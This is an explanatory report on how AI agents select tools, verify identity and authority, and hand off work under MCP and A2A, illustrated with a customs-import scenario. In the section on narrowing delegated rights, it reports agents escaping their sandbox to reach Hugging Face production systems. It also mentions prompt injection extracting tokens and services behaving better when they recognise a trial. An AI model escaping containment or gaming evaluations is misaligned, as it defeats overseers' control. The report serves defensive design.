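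Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job, but only when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the task. In those cases, praise raised nano's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when it had to compare different units, such as a 300 MB file with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Neither model ever chose a tool for the wrong region or language. An importer's agent might therefore reject a service for the wrong country but still choose one that accepts 50 items per order when the importer needs 500.

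These are two small models choosing between two tools, and larger models may do better. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were much less sensitive to order than small models, and that models with extended reasoning were almost immune. However, that study used multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents, which have right answers. Wang's results suggest that both findings can be true because position matters most when a model has no better basis for choosing. Nano's preference for the first position was 72 points with identical listings but disappeared when one tool covered the wrong region. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price premium a marketing phrase can offset, still found a strong preference for the first option among AI shopping agents.

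It is unclear how often agents face such even choices in practice. Afsar compared the descriptions of the 2,766 tools that started and found no near-duplicates by different authors. This is weak evidence that such choices are rare, because even if every server in the registry had one near-copy by another author, a random sample of 195 from 24,135 would contain less than one such pair on average. The comparison could also miss providers that describe the same service in different words.

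### Changing how registries present listings

Wang recommends that registries put capabilities and limits in structured fields, hide sales language from the choosing agent, and randomise the order of listings. With structured fields and no sales language, nano chose the capable tool in 88% of the cases with numeric limits, up from 49% when the limits and sales language were in prose. Changes on the agent's side were less reliable. A warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of the five models.

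Providers are unlikely to stop praising their own tools voluntarily, because praise brings each of them more business whatever its rivals do. If they all add it, their shares return to where they started. A registry can end this contest by removing the praise, but the remaining fields can still be false, whoever published them, so the agent needs evidence of quality that the provider did not write.

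### Usage records and ratings

Faghih and colleagues propose telling models how tools have behaved in past use. Other agents would report this behavior, and a trusted third party or a shared protocol would combine the reports.

The simplest record is a count of how many agents have used a service, but a service that is chosen early by chance can stay popular because of its count. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had agents take turns recommending songs from a list of 48 that none of them knew. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers tested 13 models in separate groups of 720 agents, with every group's counts starting at zero. With 12 of the models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did.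 When the list was also sorted by popularity, this was true of all 13. The groups departed from independent judgement several times further than people had in a similar experiment, but the comparison is rough because the songs and the task were different.

Registry operators should therefore be wary of sorting services by number of calls. Counting successes would be better. Unlike the appeal of a song, the accuracy of a duty calculation can be checked when the customs authority sends its bill. If the importer's agent reports that outcome, later agents can learn from it, and a popular but inaccurate service should lose its lead. This depends on agents reporting results, including those that arrive weeks after the call.

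Success rates create a problem for newcomers. Suppose an established service has succeeded in 960 of 1,000 jobs and a new one in three of three. Ranking by raw percentages would put the newcomer first on almost no evidence. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, so that a service with *s* successes in *n* jobs scores

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The established service then scores 95.9% and the newcomer 80%. The newcomer would need 23 successes in a row to overtake it, and may never get that many jobs if agents always choose the highest-scoring service. The usual solution is to send newcomers a small share of the work, preferably jobs where a mistake does little harm and is easy to detect. Each agent has an incentive to leave this to others, so the registry may have to organise it.

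Ratings collect judgements that a success count misses, such as whether a service explained its answer. They also affect which tool a model chooses, which makes fake ratings worth buying. When Wang showed the models star ratings in the five-model study, every model chose the promoted tool less often, by 13 to 42 points.

A registry can limit fake ratings by accepting ratings only from customers that have paid for a call. This works better for expensive services than for cheap ones. At $0.001 a call, 10,000 fake ratings cost $10, and a provider that calls its own service gets most of the money back. The registry can make faking harder by giving more weight to raters with a long history of purchases from many providers, but then it has to verify that 10,000 accounts do not all belong to one company.

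### Trial tasks and independent tests

An agent can test each candidate on a small job before choosing, instead of relying on other people's reports. The importer's agent could send last month's order to three duty services and compare their answers with the bill that customs issued. Because the bill gives the correct duty, the agent doesn't need a judge to assess the answers.

Wu and colleagues tried a more general version, in which a language model wrote the trial tasks and a reranker read the candidates' answers. On 100 vague goals, the score for the order of the first five agents rose by between 0.4% and 1.6% for three rerankers and fell by 2.7% for GPT-5.2. They describe the improvement as substantial, but these figures are modest. Trials were most useful when the candidates' answers differed, so an easy task that every agent can do is little help to the importer in choosing between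 them.

A few trials also miss occasional errors. An agent that gets one job in ten wrong has a 59% chance of passing five trials (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the importer would need 29 trials, which is hard to justify for one shipment of helmets. A provider might also recognise a trial and take more care than with ordinary work. Trials are harder to recognise if the importer mixes old orders, whose correct answers it already knows, into its normal requests. Continuing to do this after choosing a provider would show if the service gets worse.

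In independent testing, a registry or a testing organisation runs the same tasks once on every candidate and publishes the results, so customers don't each have to repeat the tests. The evaluation by Wu and colleagues took 66,740 runs, far more than a single importer could pay for. Their automatic grader agreed with human judges in about 97% of the cases the judges checked, so people don't need to read every answer.

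The main weakness of tests is that their tasks can differ from real ones. Opus 4.6 gained much less from skill packages when it had to find them in a large collection than it did in the original SkillsBench tests. The catalogues used in tests can also be unrealistic. In BFCL, the benchmark from which Faghih and colleagues took their tasks, Afsar found that 68.8% of entries exactly repeated another tool's name and description, compared with 0.4% of real MCP tools. Providers also have a reason to tune their services to a test once it affects sales.

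Testers can keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, which limits tuning to the test but also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. They can also draw tasks from customers' past jobs. For duty services, a test built from recent customs bills would be close to the real work, at least for the kinds of goods it includes. An importer of helmets would still learn little from a test that mostly covers food and clothing.

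## How an agent checks identity and authority

Suppose the importer's agent has chosen the customs broker. Before sending the order, the agent needs to verify that the Agent Card came from the broker, that nobody has changed it since, and that the computer at the listed address belongs to the broker. The broker needs to verify that the agent is authorized to act for the importer. These checks use different mechanisms, and passing one does not mean the others would pass.

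| Question | What answers it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this description? | A proof of control over a domain, or a key that belongs to a known organisation | The organisation may be a stranger with a familiar-looking name |
| Is it unaltered? | A signature over the card's contents | The publisher's own claims may be false |
| Who is answering now? | The server's TLS certificate | An intruder may control the server |
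| On whose behalf may the caller act? | An access token or another signed grant | The agent may use a valid grant for something its owner didn't want |

TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that start with `https`. When the agent connects, the server proves that it holds the private key for its domain's certificate. TLS protects only that connection, so if the agent downloads the broker's card from a registry, TLS confirms that the agent reached the registry, but not that the registry's copy matches the original. A signature stays with the card when it is copied, so the agent can use it to check the registry's copy.

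### Signing an Agent Card

*Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent framework AG2, explains that an altered card can direct calls to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how providers can sign their cards if they choose to.

1. The broker puts the card in canonical form. Two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing and field order, which would give different signatures. A standard called RFC 8785 fixes one form, with fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces.
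2. It leaves out the `signatures` field, because a signature cannot cover itself.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address for the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together with its private key, in a format called JSON Web Signature (RFC 7515), and adds the result to the card.

To verify the card, the importer's agent fetches the public key, removes the signatures, rebuilds the canonical form and uses the key to check the signature against that form. Suppose an attacker has added one letter to the endpoint address and changed nothing else. The relevant part of the canonical card changes from the first line to the second.

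```json
{"name":"Customs Duty Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://duty.example/a2a/v1"}]}
{"name":"Customs Duty Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://dutty.example/a2a/v1"}]}
```

The signature depends on a hash of the text, so the two lines need different signatures. A toy version of RSA, one of the permitted methods, shows why the attacker cannot produce the new one. Let the hash of the genuine card be 4 and that of the altered card 9. The broker's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. The broker signs by raising the hash to the power 7 and taking the remainder after division by 33:

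4⁷ mod 33 = 16.

Anyone can check this signature with the public key by calculating 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash of the genuine card. With the altered card, the agent computes a hash of 9 but still gets 4 from the signature, so it rejects the card. A valid signature for the altered card would be 9⁷ mod 33 = 15, but the attacker needs the private key to calculate it. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits.

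Canonical form is also likely to cause false alarms. The specification's detailed rules require keeping an optional field such as `"streaming": false` if the provider set it explicitly, but its listed verification steps require removing properties with default values, without mentioning this exception. A programmer who follows only the list will remove the field, get a different text and reject a genuine card.

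The more serious limitation, as with ARD catalogues, is that an attacker can replace the card, its signature and the address of the public key together. The agent therefore has to compare the key with one it already associates with the broker, or at least check that the key's address is on the broker's domain. Ghumare stresses that signing protects a card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. That decision matters most when a card imitates a trusted one.

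An attacker can also delete the signature, which works against any client that accepts unsigned cards. Old cards are a risk too, because the required header fields don't include a date. A card that lists an abandoned address still passes the signature check until the broker retires the key.

### Linking a key to an organisation

A domain proof is the most common way to link a key to an organisation. A registry gives the applicant a one-time value, the applicant publishes it in the domain's DNS records, and the registry looks it up. The official MCP Registry accepts such a proof for its namespaces. The proof shows that the applicant controlled a domain, such as `duty.example`, at that moment, but not that the domain belongs to a licensed customs broker.

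A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that points to a document containing its owner's public keys. The owner proves control by signing a fresh random number with the matching private key. Some kinds of DID don't depend on a domain, so a broker could keep its DID when it moves to a new web address. But a DID alone identifies only whoever holds the key, and anyone can create one.

A verifiable credential adds a signed statement from somebody else. For example, a customs authority could sign a statement that the owner of a certain DID is a licensed broker. The importer's agent would check the authority's signature and ask the broker to prove that it holds the DID's private key. A thief who copied the credential could not pass that second check. A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets a remote agent request such credentials from its client during a task.

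AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an "Agent Badge", a verifiable credential that can contain a complete Agent Card. A company can use an agent identifier from its existing login provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, or issue its own. AGNTCY notes that verifying a badge establishes where it came from, but whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision.

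### Authority on loan

The importer could give its agent a password, but the agent could then do everything the importer can. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages, lets the agent carry a limited token instead. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes such a token as the owner's authority "on loan".

Suppose the customs-data company keeps the importer's past declarations on an MCP server that the agent has never used. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies how the agent gets access.

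1. The agent sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a file that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a login page in the importer's browser. Its request names the MCP server it wants to use and the permissions it needs, called scopes.
3. The agent also makes up a secret and sends only its hash.
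4. The importer logs in and approves. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser.
5. The agent exchanges the code for a token by revealing the secret. Someone who intercepted the code could not use it, because nobody can feasibly work out the secret from its hash.
6. The agent sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

The token's scope limits what the agent may do, for instance to reading declarations but not filing them. Its audience limits where the agent may use it. Without an audience, a dishonest server could present the agent's token to another server that accepts tokens from the same issuer. If the agent later tries to file a declaration, the server names the missing scope and the agent can ask the importer for it. Dissanayaka points out that a valid grant does not show that the agent should have asked for the extra permission.

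The customs-data company may need to use a storage service to answer the request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the company from forwarding the agent's token to that service. The company must obtain a separate token for the storage service, so a token leaked from one service can't be used at the other.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so all of this applies only to servers that require it. For a server on the user's own machine, the client should take credentials from the local environment instead.

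### What changed in July 2026

The audience rule is older than the latest version of MCP. Clients have had to name the target server since June 2025, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements in the new version.

| Refinement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Clearer rules for finding the authorization server | The client may ask the wrong one for permission |
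| The client must check the issuer's name in a reply, if there is one | A malicious authorization server may obtain another server's code |
| A client's credentials stay with the issuer that created them | The client may reuse them at an unrelated server |
| A client that registers must state whether it is a web or desktop program | Authorization servers may reject desktop programs by mistake |
| The client keeps its earlier scopes when it asks for more | It may lose a permission in the middle of a job |
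| Guidance on refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens | A long job may outlast a short-lived token |

The check on the issuer's name is the main security fix, but authorization servers are only advised to include their name. If a server omits its name and hasn't announced that it will include it, the client skips the check. The maintainers expect a later version to require the name.

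The new version also discourages an older method in which each client registers automatically with each authorization server. Model Context Protocol (2026) promises to remove this method eventually. Its replacement, described in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), is a file on the client's own domain. The file's address serves as the client's name, and the authorization server downloads the file to identify the client. A company with 20 agents that each deal with 30 partners would need 600 registrations under the old method, but only 20 files under the new one.

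The Model Context Protocol maintainers' proposal, *Enable URL-based Client Registration*, summarises its idea as "trust flows from the client's domain, not prior registration". That trust is weak for desktop programs, because another program on the same computer can give the desktop program's file address as its own and receive the authorization code locally. Authorization servers should therefore show an extra warning when a client accepts replies only on the user's machine.

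### Approvals that pass up a chain

A2A also has to handle cases where the agent that needs permission is several steps away from the person who can give it. Suppose the importer's agent asks the broker's agent to file a declaration, and the broker's agent delegates this to a specialised filing agent, which needs the importer's approval and access to the importer's customs account.

1. The filing agent changes the state of its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs.
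2. The broker's agent cannot grant this, so it puts its own task into the same state and passes the request up.
3. The importer's agent shows the request to the importer.
4. The importer logs in on the customs authority's website and approves.
5. The authority sends a token directly to the filing agent, which resumes work.

The request passes through the broker's agent, but the token does not. If the token travelled back down the chain, every agent in it and anyone with access to those agents' logs could read the token. A prompt injection in any of those agents might also extract it. The specification therefore requires a separate channel unless the agents have agreed on another method. If they send credentials through the chain, it recommends encrypting them so that only the filing agent can read them, and binding them to that agent so that nobody else can use them.

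The broker's agent could shorten or distort the wording of the request on the way up, so the importer should rely on the description that the customs authority displays, not the one that arrived through the chain.

A2A standardises how an agent asks for approval, but not what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, the working draft states that entering `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` does not authorise anything by itself, and that agents must not assume an approval covers later messages in the same task unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for it. If the importer approves one declaration, the filing agent should not treat this as permission to file a second.

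Such limits are hard to enforce automatically because an A2A message has no field that specifies the skill the client wants. An MCP call includes the tool's name, so a company can allow `get_duty_rate` and require approval for `file_declaration`. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the intended action in advance. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, since otherwise a client could grant itself new rights by declaring them. AGNTCY also proposes a token tied to one task, one agent and one action, but its identity service does not yet issue such tokens.

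### Why rights should only narrow

When an agent delegates, the delegate's rights should be no wider than its own. If *R*ₖ is the set of rights held by the *k*-th agent in a chain, and *D*ₖ is what the agent before it chose to pass on, then

*R*ₖ = *R*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *D*ₖ.

The symbol ∩ means that only rights in both sets are kept. If the importer allows its agent to spend £500 and that agent authorises the broker's agent to spend £800, the broker's agent may still spend only £500.

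Without this rule, an agent could gain rights by delegating. The broker's agent can probably read the declarations of many customers. If it used that access for anyone who asked, the importer's agent could get a competitor's declarations through it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own wider rights on a caller's behalf. The broker's agent should therefore use only the importer's rights when acting for the importer.

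AGNTCY supports its case for task-bound rights with an OpenAI evaluation in which agents that were meant to solve a security benchmark escaped their sandbox and reached production systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The example only partly supports the argument, because the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw that a narrower token would not have fixed. Narrow rights do limit what an agent can do with credentials it holds legitimately or finds along the way.

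### Proposals to attest capabilities

Some researchers want signatures to cover an agent's abilities and rights as well as its name. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. An attacker who took over the operator's servers could not then pass off different code as the developer's.

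In InterSAGE, each skill or tool that an agent advertises is a verifiable credential from its supplier. The credential names the agent's decentralized identifier (DID), so another agent cannot copy it. The agent's signed credentials also set its maximum rights, which each stage from developer to running agent can only reduce, so a later mistake in a company's access rules could not widen them. Zou and colleagues compared InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts and concluded that no other design combines all its parts. Their positioning paper leaves security proofs, performance tests and experience of real use to later publications, so no results support the design yet.

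Rodriguez proposes a naming system with a simpler form of attestation. An organisation signs a token that lists what its agent may claim to do, and the list can include only abilities that fit the agent's name. An agent named under `/workflow/approval` can claim to approve invoices but not to make payments. Rodriguez found that such names could describe all 369 tools in a sample from five agent frameworks, and that searches of 10,000 simulated registrations returned the right entries. Neither test checked whether an agent could do what its token listed.

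Zhang and colleagues' system of root, registries and resolvers for finding agents has the most developed identity checks of the three. To register, an agent creates a pair of keys and proves control of its domain. The registry then issues certificates and records the event in a transparency log, which outsiders can inspect for unexpected changes. A client can choose among three levels of checking.

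| Level | What the client checks |
|---|---|
| Basic | The agent's two certificates, over a connection in which both sides prove their identity |
| Enhanced | Also the transparency log, to detect silent changes to the registration |
| Advanced | Also that signed DNS records list the same public key as the certificate |

In tests of the prototype, registration took 58 milliseconds on average, and the system handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. The tests measured only speed and did not include attempts to register under false pretences or get past the checks. The prototype's "agent review" took four milliseconds and checked the agent's name. No step in the published procedure runs the agent to see whether it can do what it claims. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe results or misuse tools.

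There is also disagreement about whether agents need new identity systems. Tabata argues that MCP's changes apply long-established practices and that companies don't need a fundamentally new model. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on authentication, treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs access to other services. Zou and colleagues object that OAuth was designed for a person who authorises an application, and that a TLS certificate does not show who built an agent or what code it runs. The existing standards seem sufficient for an importer that calls one known server. The objection is stronger for chains of agents from several companies, where A2A still has no common format for an approval.

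### Honest identity and honest behaviour

A signature proves origin, but it does not prove that the signer is competent or well-intentioned. For example, a duty service can have a genuine domain, certificate and credentials and still list more countries than it covers.

Defenders of identity checks can reply that accountable signers have a reason to behave better. If customers can trace a bad result to the broker, they can leave, complain to the registry or sue. Let *g* be what a provider gains by cheating once, *d* the chance that customers trace it to the provider's name, and *V* the value of future business under that name. Cheating pays if

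*g* > *dV*.

If an established broker could gain £2,000 by cheating but has a 50% chance of being caught and losing £50,000 of future business, its expected loss is £25,000, so it should stay honest.

This argument depends on new names being expensive. Suppose the provider can start again under another domain for £10, and customers treat the new name as well as the old one. Being caught then costs the provider £10 instead of £50,000, and its expected loss falls to £5. The loss is even smaller if the provider can issue itself new identifiers for free.

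A registry can make a new name more expensive by requiring a deposit that a provider can lose by cheating. In this example, the deposit would have to exceed £4,000, because a cheating provider loses it only half the time. The registry could instead verify a company's legal registration, or rank newcomers low until they have a record. These measures also burden honest newcomers, and a small developer with a good duty service may not have £4,000 for a deposit.

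Even expensive names do little about errors the provider doesn't know it is making. They also don't deter someone who steals the broker's key, because the thief keeps the gain while the broker loses its customers.

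## How work is handed over and combined

Once the importer's and broker's agents have accepted each other's credentials, the importer's agent can send the order. Under A2A, the job usually becomes a task, a record with its own identifier and state that both agents can refer to until the work ends.

### One customs task from request to result

The helmet order could go through these steps.

1. The importer's agent sends a message that contains a request in ordinary language and the order as JSON. A message can also contain files or web addresses.
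2. The broker's agent creates a task in the state `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`. It returns an identifier for the task and another for the context, which groups everything the two agents exchange about these helmets.
3. The broker's agent starts work and changes the state to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`.
4. The tariff code depends on the material of the shells, which the order leaves out. The broker's agent changes the state to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a question.
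5. The importer's agent finds the answer, polycarbonate, in an email from the factory. It sends a second message with the same task identifier, and the work resumes.
6. The broker's agent attaches its calculation to the task as an artifact, which is A2A's term for a task's output.
7. It changes the state to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`.

With the field names in Google Cloud's reference to the v1 definitions, the finished task could look like this.

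```json
{
  "id": "task-helmets-1",
  "contextId": "ctx-helmets",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "duty-v1",
      "name": "duty_calculation",
      "parts": [
        {
          "mediaType": "application/json",
          "data": {
            "tariffCode": "6506101000",
            "customsValue": 10000,
            "ratePercent": 4,
            "duty": 400,
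            "currency": "GBP"
          }
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The state determines what the client agent can do next.

| Kind of state | States | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | Wait, or ask the remote agent to cancel |
| Interrupted | Input required, authorisation required | Supply the missing information or approval |
| Terminal | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | Read the outcome, or start a new task |

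A ninth value, `TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED`, means the task's state is unknown. The broker's agent can reject a task as soon as it arrives or later, for instance if it finds that the order includes goods it doesn't handle.

A task in a terminal state cannot restart, so if the importer then changes the order to 600 helmets, its agent has to start a new task. *Life of a Task*, a guide in the A2A documentation, explains that the new message should use the same context and list the old task as a reference. The broker's agent can produce a second calculation under the same artifact name. The protocol doesn't link the two versions, so the importer's agent must keep track of which one is current.

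For a quick question, the broker's agent may reply with a plain message instead of creating a task. Ghumare warns programmers that a client must accept such a message as a complete answer, since a client that waits for a task to finish would wait forever.

### Polling, streaming and webhooks

By default, the client's first call stays open until the task reaches an interrupted or terminal state. This is convenient for a five-second answer, but during a twenty-minute job, network equipment between the two agents may close the connection first. The client can avoid this by setting `returnImmediately` to true and then following the task in one of three ways.

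With polling, the client asks for the task's state at regular intervals. This works even if the client is behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections, but most requests return an unchanged state. Checking a twenty-minute job every ten seconds takes 120 requests, although the state may change only four times.

With streaming, the client keeps one connection open and the remote agent sends each change as it happens. `streaming` is set to false in the customs broker's card, so the importer's agent cannot use this method.

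With a webhook, the remote agent sends updates to a web address that the client provides. The importer's agent doesn't need to keep a connection open, but it needs an address that the broker can reach. Ghumare describes precautions for both sides. The broker's agent should refuse to send updates to private network addresses, because an attacker could otherwise use the agent to reach machines inside somebody's network. The importer's agent should check that it created the task named in the update and expect some updates to arrive twice.

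### An MCP call since July 2026

If the importer's agent already has the tariff code, it can call `get_duty_rate` over MCP instead of delegating the calculation. Until July 2026, the client and server began with a handshake, after which the server could open a session and store information that later requests depended on. The new version removed both the handshake and the session, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Each request now includes the information the server needs to interpret it.

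```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_duty_rate",
    "arguments": { "tariff_code": "6506101000", "origin": "CN" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "importer-agent", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
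        "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A provider that runs the service on 20 machines can send this request to any of them, and the machines don't need shared storage for sessions. If a job needs memory between calls, the server creates an identifier, called a handle, and returns it in a result. To continue a half-finished customs declaration, for example, the model would pass the handle back with each later call. In Model Context Protocol, handles are preferred to hidden sessions because the model can see a handle and use it with several tools.

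The server can also request information without keeping a connection open. It returns a result of type `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with that information attached.

If the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request. Repeating a rate lookup is harmless, but if the tool files declarations, the server may have finished the first call before the connection broke, and the second call could file a duplicate. The `idempotentHint` annotation indicates whether repeating a call is safe, if the client trusts the server that set it.

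Long jobs in MCP use the Tasks extension, which replaces an experimental version from 2025. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes two problems with the earlier version. Client and server had to compare their support for tasks at several levels, and the client had to hold a connection open whenever the server needed an answer, which tasks were meant to avoid.

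1. The client declares in its request that it can handle tasks, as in the example above.
2. The server decides whether to return the result at once or to create a task. If it creates one, it returns an identifier, a suggested interval for polling and a time after which it may delete the task.
3. The client polls with `tasks/get`.
4. If the server needs information, its next reply contains the question. The client answers with `tasks/update` and continues polling.
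5. The last reply contains the result.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to store the task before returning its identifier, so that the first poll always finds it. It also advises clients to save the identifier in case they crash. A client can request cancellation, but the server may finish the work anyway.

The status `failed` is only for errors in the protocol's own exchange. If the duty tool runs and reports that the tariff code doesn't exist, the task's status is `completed`, and the error is marked inside the result. A client that checks only the status would pass the error message to the next step as if it were a duty rate.

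### Four ways to combine agents

To find the cost of each helmet on arrival, the importer needs a tariff code, a duty rate, a freight quote and an exchange rate. Several arrangements could produce them.

| Arrangement | Who decides the next step | In the helmet example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The programmer, in advance | Classify, look up the rate, add freight, convert | Later steps accept whatever arrives |
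| Orchestrator | One central agent | The importer's agent assigns each part and combines the results | Everything waits for one agent |
| Peers | Each agent, for its own part | The broker's agent hires a freight agent | The importer may not know who did the work |
| Bidding | The bidders and the buyer | Three brokers quote, and the importer's agent picks one | Quotes cost time and reveal the order |

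A fixed pipeline is predictable and cheap to run, and it suits jobs whose steps never change. A program can run it without calling a model to choose the next step. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a typical failure in a pipeline that estimated probabilities. The later stages didn't check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the pipeline gave a confident answer based on very little.

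An orchestrator can change the plan when a result looks wrong, and it gives the system one place to check the work. But it has to read every result, so it can become slow or lose track of details.

Peers can delegate work further without asking a central agent. A2A Protocol's *Meet the A2A CLI* (2026) notes that any A2A agent can act as a client to another. But a remote agent's workings are hidden, so the importer may never learn that a third company saw its order. Peers can also get stuck in loops where each waits for or questions another. When they discuss a problem until they agree, the majority can be wrong. In another case from the probability study, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view.

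Bidding follows the pattern of Smith's Contract Net from 1980. A2A has no message type for bids, but its guide to tasks suggests that agents can settle the scope in plain messages before creating a task. The importer's agent could ask three brokers for a price this way, then send the task to one. Agents in the Microsoft researchers' simulated market tended to take the first offer, so a deadline for bids, as in Smith's design, would be useful here too. Bidding is hard to justify for a lookup that costs a few pence, because reading and comparing the quotes may cost more than the lookup itself.

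Real systems mix these arrangements. An agent can also write a short program that calls several tools in sequence, which removes some of the messages between steps.

### Where meaning gets lost between steps

Each agent passes on only part of what it knows. The next agent has to fill the gaps, and a language model will usually fill them with something reasonable.

If the freight agent returns `"cost": 1000`, meaning US dollars, and the orchestrator adds it to an order in pounds, the total will be wrong. At $1.30 to the pound, the freight should add about £769, so the total is about £231 too high. Dates can cause similar errors. A rate valid from `03/04/2026` starts on 4 March for an American reader and 3 April for a British one, so they apply different rates to a shipment that arrives between those dates.

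Unstated assumptions are harder to find, because no field looks ambiguous. The artifact above gives a customs value of £10,000, the price of the helmets. UK duty normally applies to the value including transport to the border. With £769 of freight, the duty would be 4% of £10,769, or about £431 instead of £400. The freight agent and the duty agent could both do their jobs correctly, and the total would still be wrong because neither had been told that the duty depended on the freight cost.

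The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites a classification that divides such faults into four kinds: missing data, references that come to point to something else, corrupted content, and requests to an agent that lacks the necessary ability. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, that agents delegating part of a job often dropped, narrowed or broadened a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. This is another reason to enforce a spending limit in the payment system as well as stating it in a message.

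Structured data prevents some of these errors. A freight quote with separate fields for amount, currency, date in year-month-day order, and services included leaves the recipient less to guess. A2A allows such data in any message or artifact, but the sender has to choose the fields. Agents can also restate the terms before acting. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe negotiating agents that compared their copies of a contract line by line before filing them. This caught differences that the protocol doesn't check for.

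### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose the whole import job takes eight steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight succeed is

0.95⁸ = 0.663,

or about 66%. If the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. Its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the chance for the whole job becomes

0.9975⁸ = 0.980,

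or 98%. This calculation assumes that the agent notices every failure and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. To relax both assumptions, let *p* be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *d* the chance that the agent detects a failure, and *r* the chance that a retry after a failure succeeds. Each step then succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*.

| Failures detected | Retries that succeed | One step | All eight steps |
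|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | – | 95.0% | 66% |
| All | 95% | 99.75% | 98% |
| Half | 95% | 97.4% | 81% |
| All | 40% | 97.0% | 78% |
| Half | 40% | 96.0% | 72% |

A plausible error reduces both *d* and *r*. If the duty service crashes, the agent receives an error and tries again. If the service returns 6% instead of 4%, the answer has the right type and is in a normal range, so nothing triggers a retry. Even if the agent asks again, the service will probably read the same outdated table and return 6%.

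Retries also change which failures remain. In the row where half of failures are detected and 95% of retries succeed, at least 95% of the remaining failures are ones the agent didn't notice on the first attempt. The importer sees far fewer crashes and may conclude that the system has become trustworthy, even though it makes as many silent mistakes as before. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a survey of practitioners that supports this concern. The survey found that failures visible only through special monitoring were the most underdetected risk in live systems.

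Voting is an alternative that doesn't require the agent to detect failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using redundancy and consensus to improve reliability. If three agents do each step and the majority answer is used, a step succeeds when at least two are right. If each agent is right 95% of the time, a step succeeds 99.3% of the time and all eight steps succeed about 94% of the time, for three times the work. But this calculation also assumes independent errors. Three agents that read the same outdated page will all give the same wrong answer, 6%.

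A better check uses a different source or method. The importer's agent could compare the rate with the customs authority's own table, or recalculate the duty from the value and the rate. Agents rarely do this unless told to. Shekkizhar and colleagues examined more than 2,500 runs and found none in which an agent fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, a lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, and filed its report with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". Designers of composed systems therefore have to make verification a separate step.

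### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Cemri and Pan (2025) produced the standard catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams and derived 14 types of failure. Human annotators agreed closely when applying the categories (kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then labelled the larger collection. The systems they studied failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks.

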